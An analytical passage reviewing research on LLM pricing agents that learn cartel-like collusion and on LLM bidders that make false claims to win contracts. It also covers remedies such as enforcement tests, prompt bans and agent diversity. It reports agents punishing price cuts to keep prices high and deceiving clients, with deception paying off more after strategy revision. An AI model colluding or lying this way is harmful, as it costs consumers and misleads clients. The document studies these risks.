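Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices don't prove that sellers are cooperating conditionally. They copied running markets, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and checked whether its rival responded. Most prompted models either didn't respond or responded no more than an ordinary competitor would. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

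Training could produce a real cartel, however. Tran and Yu trained a small Qwen model against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to play tit-for-tat by matching its rival's last price. Two copies of it then charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In four of nine training runs, the copies also punished a 10% price cut enough to make it unprofitable. An agent trained against tit-for-tat earned the same profit when paired with a copy of itself, but neither copy responded to a price cut.

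#### One policy, two verdicts

Suppose all four sellers in Lee's market use agents from the same fleet. Each agent charges 2.05 as long as everyone did so in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1.33 for good. These agents are conditional cooperators. Each earns 0.20 per period while they cooperate, compared with 0.08 at the competitive price. With Lee's demand formula, a seller that undercuts the others can earn at most 0.36, and only once. If the chance of another period is above about 56%, undercutting therefore doesn't pay, and cooperation is a stable norm.

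The result looks different once customers are included:

| Per period | Price 1.33 | Price 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Benefit to consumers | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 |

The sellers gain 0.48 and consumers lose 0.66. A study that measured only the agents' payoffs would count this as a success for cooperation.

Whether competition between fleets spreads collusion depends on whether the fleets share customers. If each fleet serves a different town, the colluding fleet earns about two and a half times as much as a competitive one, and operators who copy the most profitable fleet will copy collusion. But if two sellers hold their price at 2.05 in a town where two others charge 1.33, they earn about 0.03 each and the others 0.15. Customers can switch to the cheaper sellers, so the fourth premise fails and competition works against the cartel.

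### Deception in bidding for contracts

Agents competing for the same customers may win by misleading them, so competition doesn't always protect customers. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each of two bidders had a private description of its real abilities, while the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played the client and checked the bidders' claims against their real abilities.

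For all six models, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim when each agent made a single bid and its instructions didn't mention deception. Agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their strategies. After this, where the instructions allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims than before.

The experiment is evidence that clients who can't check claims reward more persuasive lies. It is weaker evidence that deception emerges through evolution, which is how Ying and colleagues describe it. The agents already lied in nearly every session, so the experiment can't show how lying begins. The agents also revised their own strategies, which is individual learning rather than selection between groups. If other companies copied the winning bidder, they would copy its lies as well.

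### Can competition widen cooperation?

Competition between groups can also favour groups that get along with outsiders. Choi and Bowles note that early human groups that avoided hostility could use land that would otherwise have been a buffer zone, share risks with neighbours and trade over long distances. In their model, trade gives tolerant groups no advantage in competition with other groups, but it would if groups grew with their income.

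Shared norms can also extend cooperation, as the Turkana ban on raiding one another does. Alliances can cross cultural boundaries, as in the Rendille's good relations with the Samburu. Chen's agents treated outsiders as well as they treated insiders when they had seen everyone do so.

This evidence shows that cooperation can cover very large groups, but not that it will eventually include everyone. The Turkana still raid other peoples, and an alliance that wins because of its size needs a rival to defeat. Wider cooperation also isn't always good for the public. If several fleets of pricing agents adopted a common norm against undercutting each other, they would form a larger cartel.

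### Remedies and their limits

Operators can change what they reward. In the pricing example, a fleet that charges the competitive price scores higher if the score includes the benefit to consumers (1.35 compared with 1.16). But someone has to measure that benefit, and a company that keeps the profits has little reason to use such a score. Behaviour that the score leaves out can get worse, as accuracy did when Pilgrim and colleagues penalised agents only for the length of their answers.

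Telling agents not to collude is easier, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that such instructions affected GPT-5 mini. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

An outside enforcer could use Tran and Yu's test to find agents that punish price cuts. The test requires a copy of the market, and it may miss agents that punish only large or repeated cuts. Prices can also be too high for other reasons, so a market whose agents pass the test isn't necessarily competitive.

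Regulators could also encourage sellers to use different systems. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two identical far-sighted LLM agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent maximized only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. Pairing an LLM agent with a simpler learning algorithm reduced it to between 2% and 8%. But a large and a small version of the same model still charged 21% more, and in Lee's market the mixture of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive.

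Chen suggests paying attention to the earliest interactions of agents that favour their own group, since their later behaviour follows from these. Chen also tested ways to repair a group after two members had exploited a third. A public reprimand from the rest of the group worked better than an apology or returning the points, but it also restored the victim's bias toward the group. GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 2.3 points without any repair and 9.3 after a reprimand.
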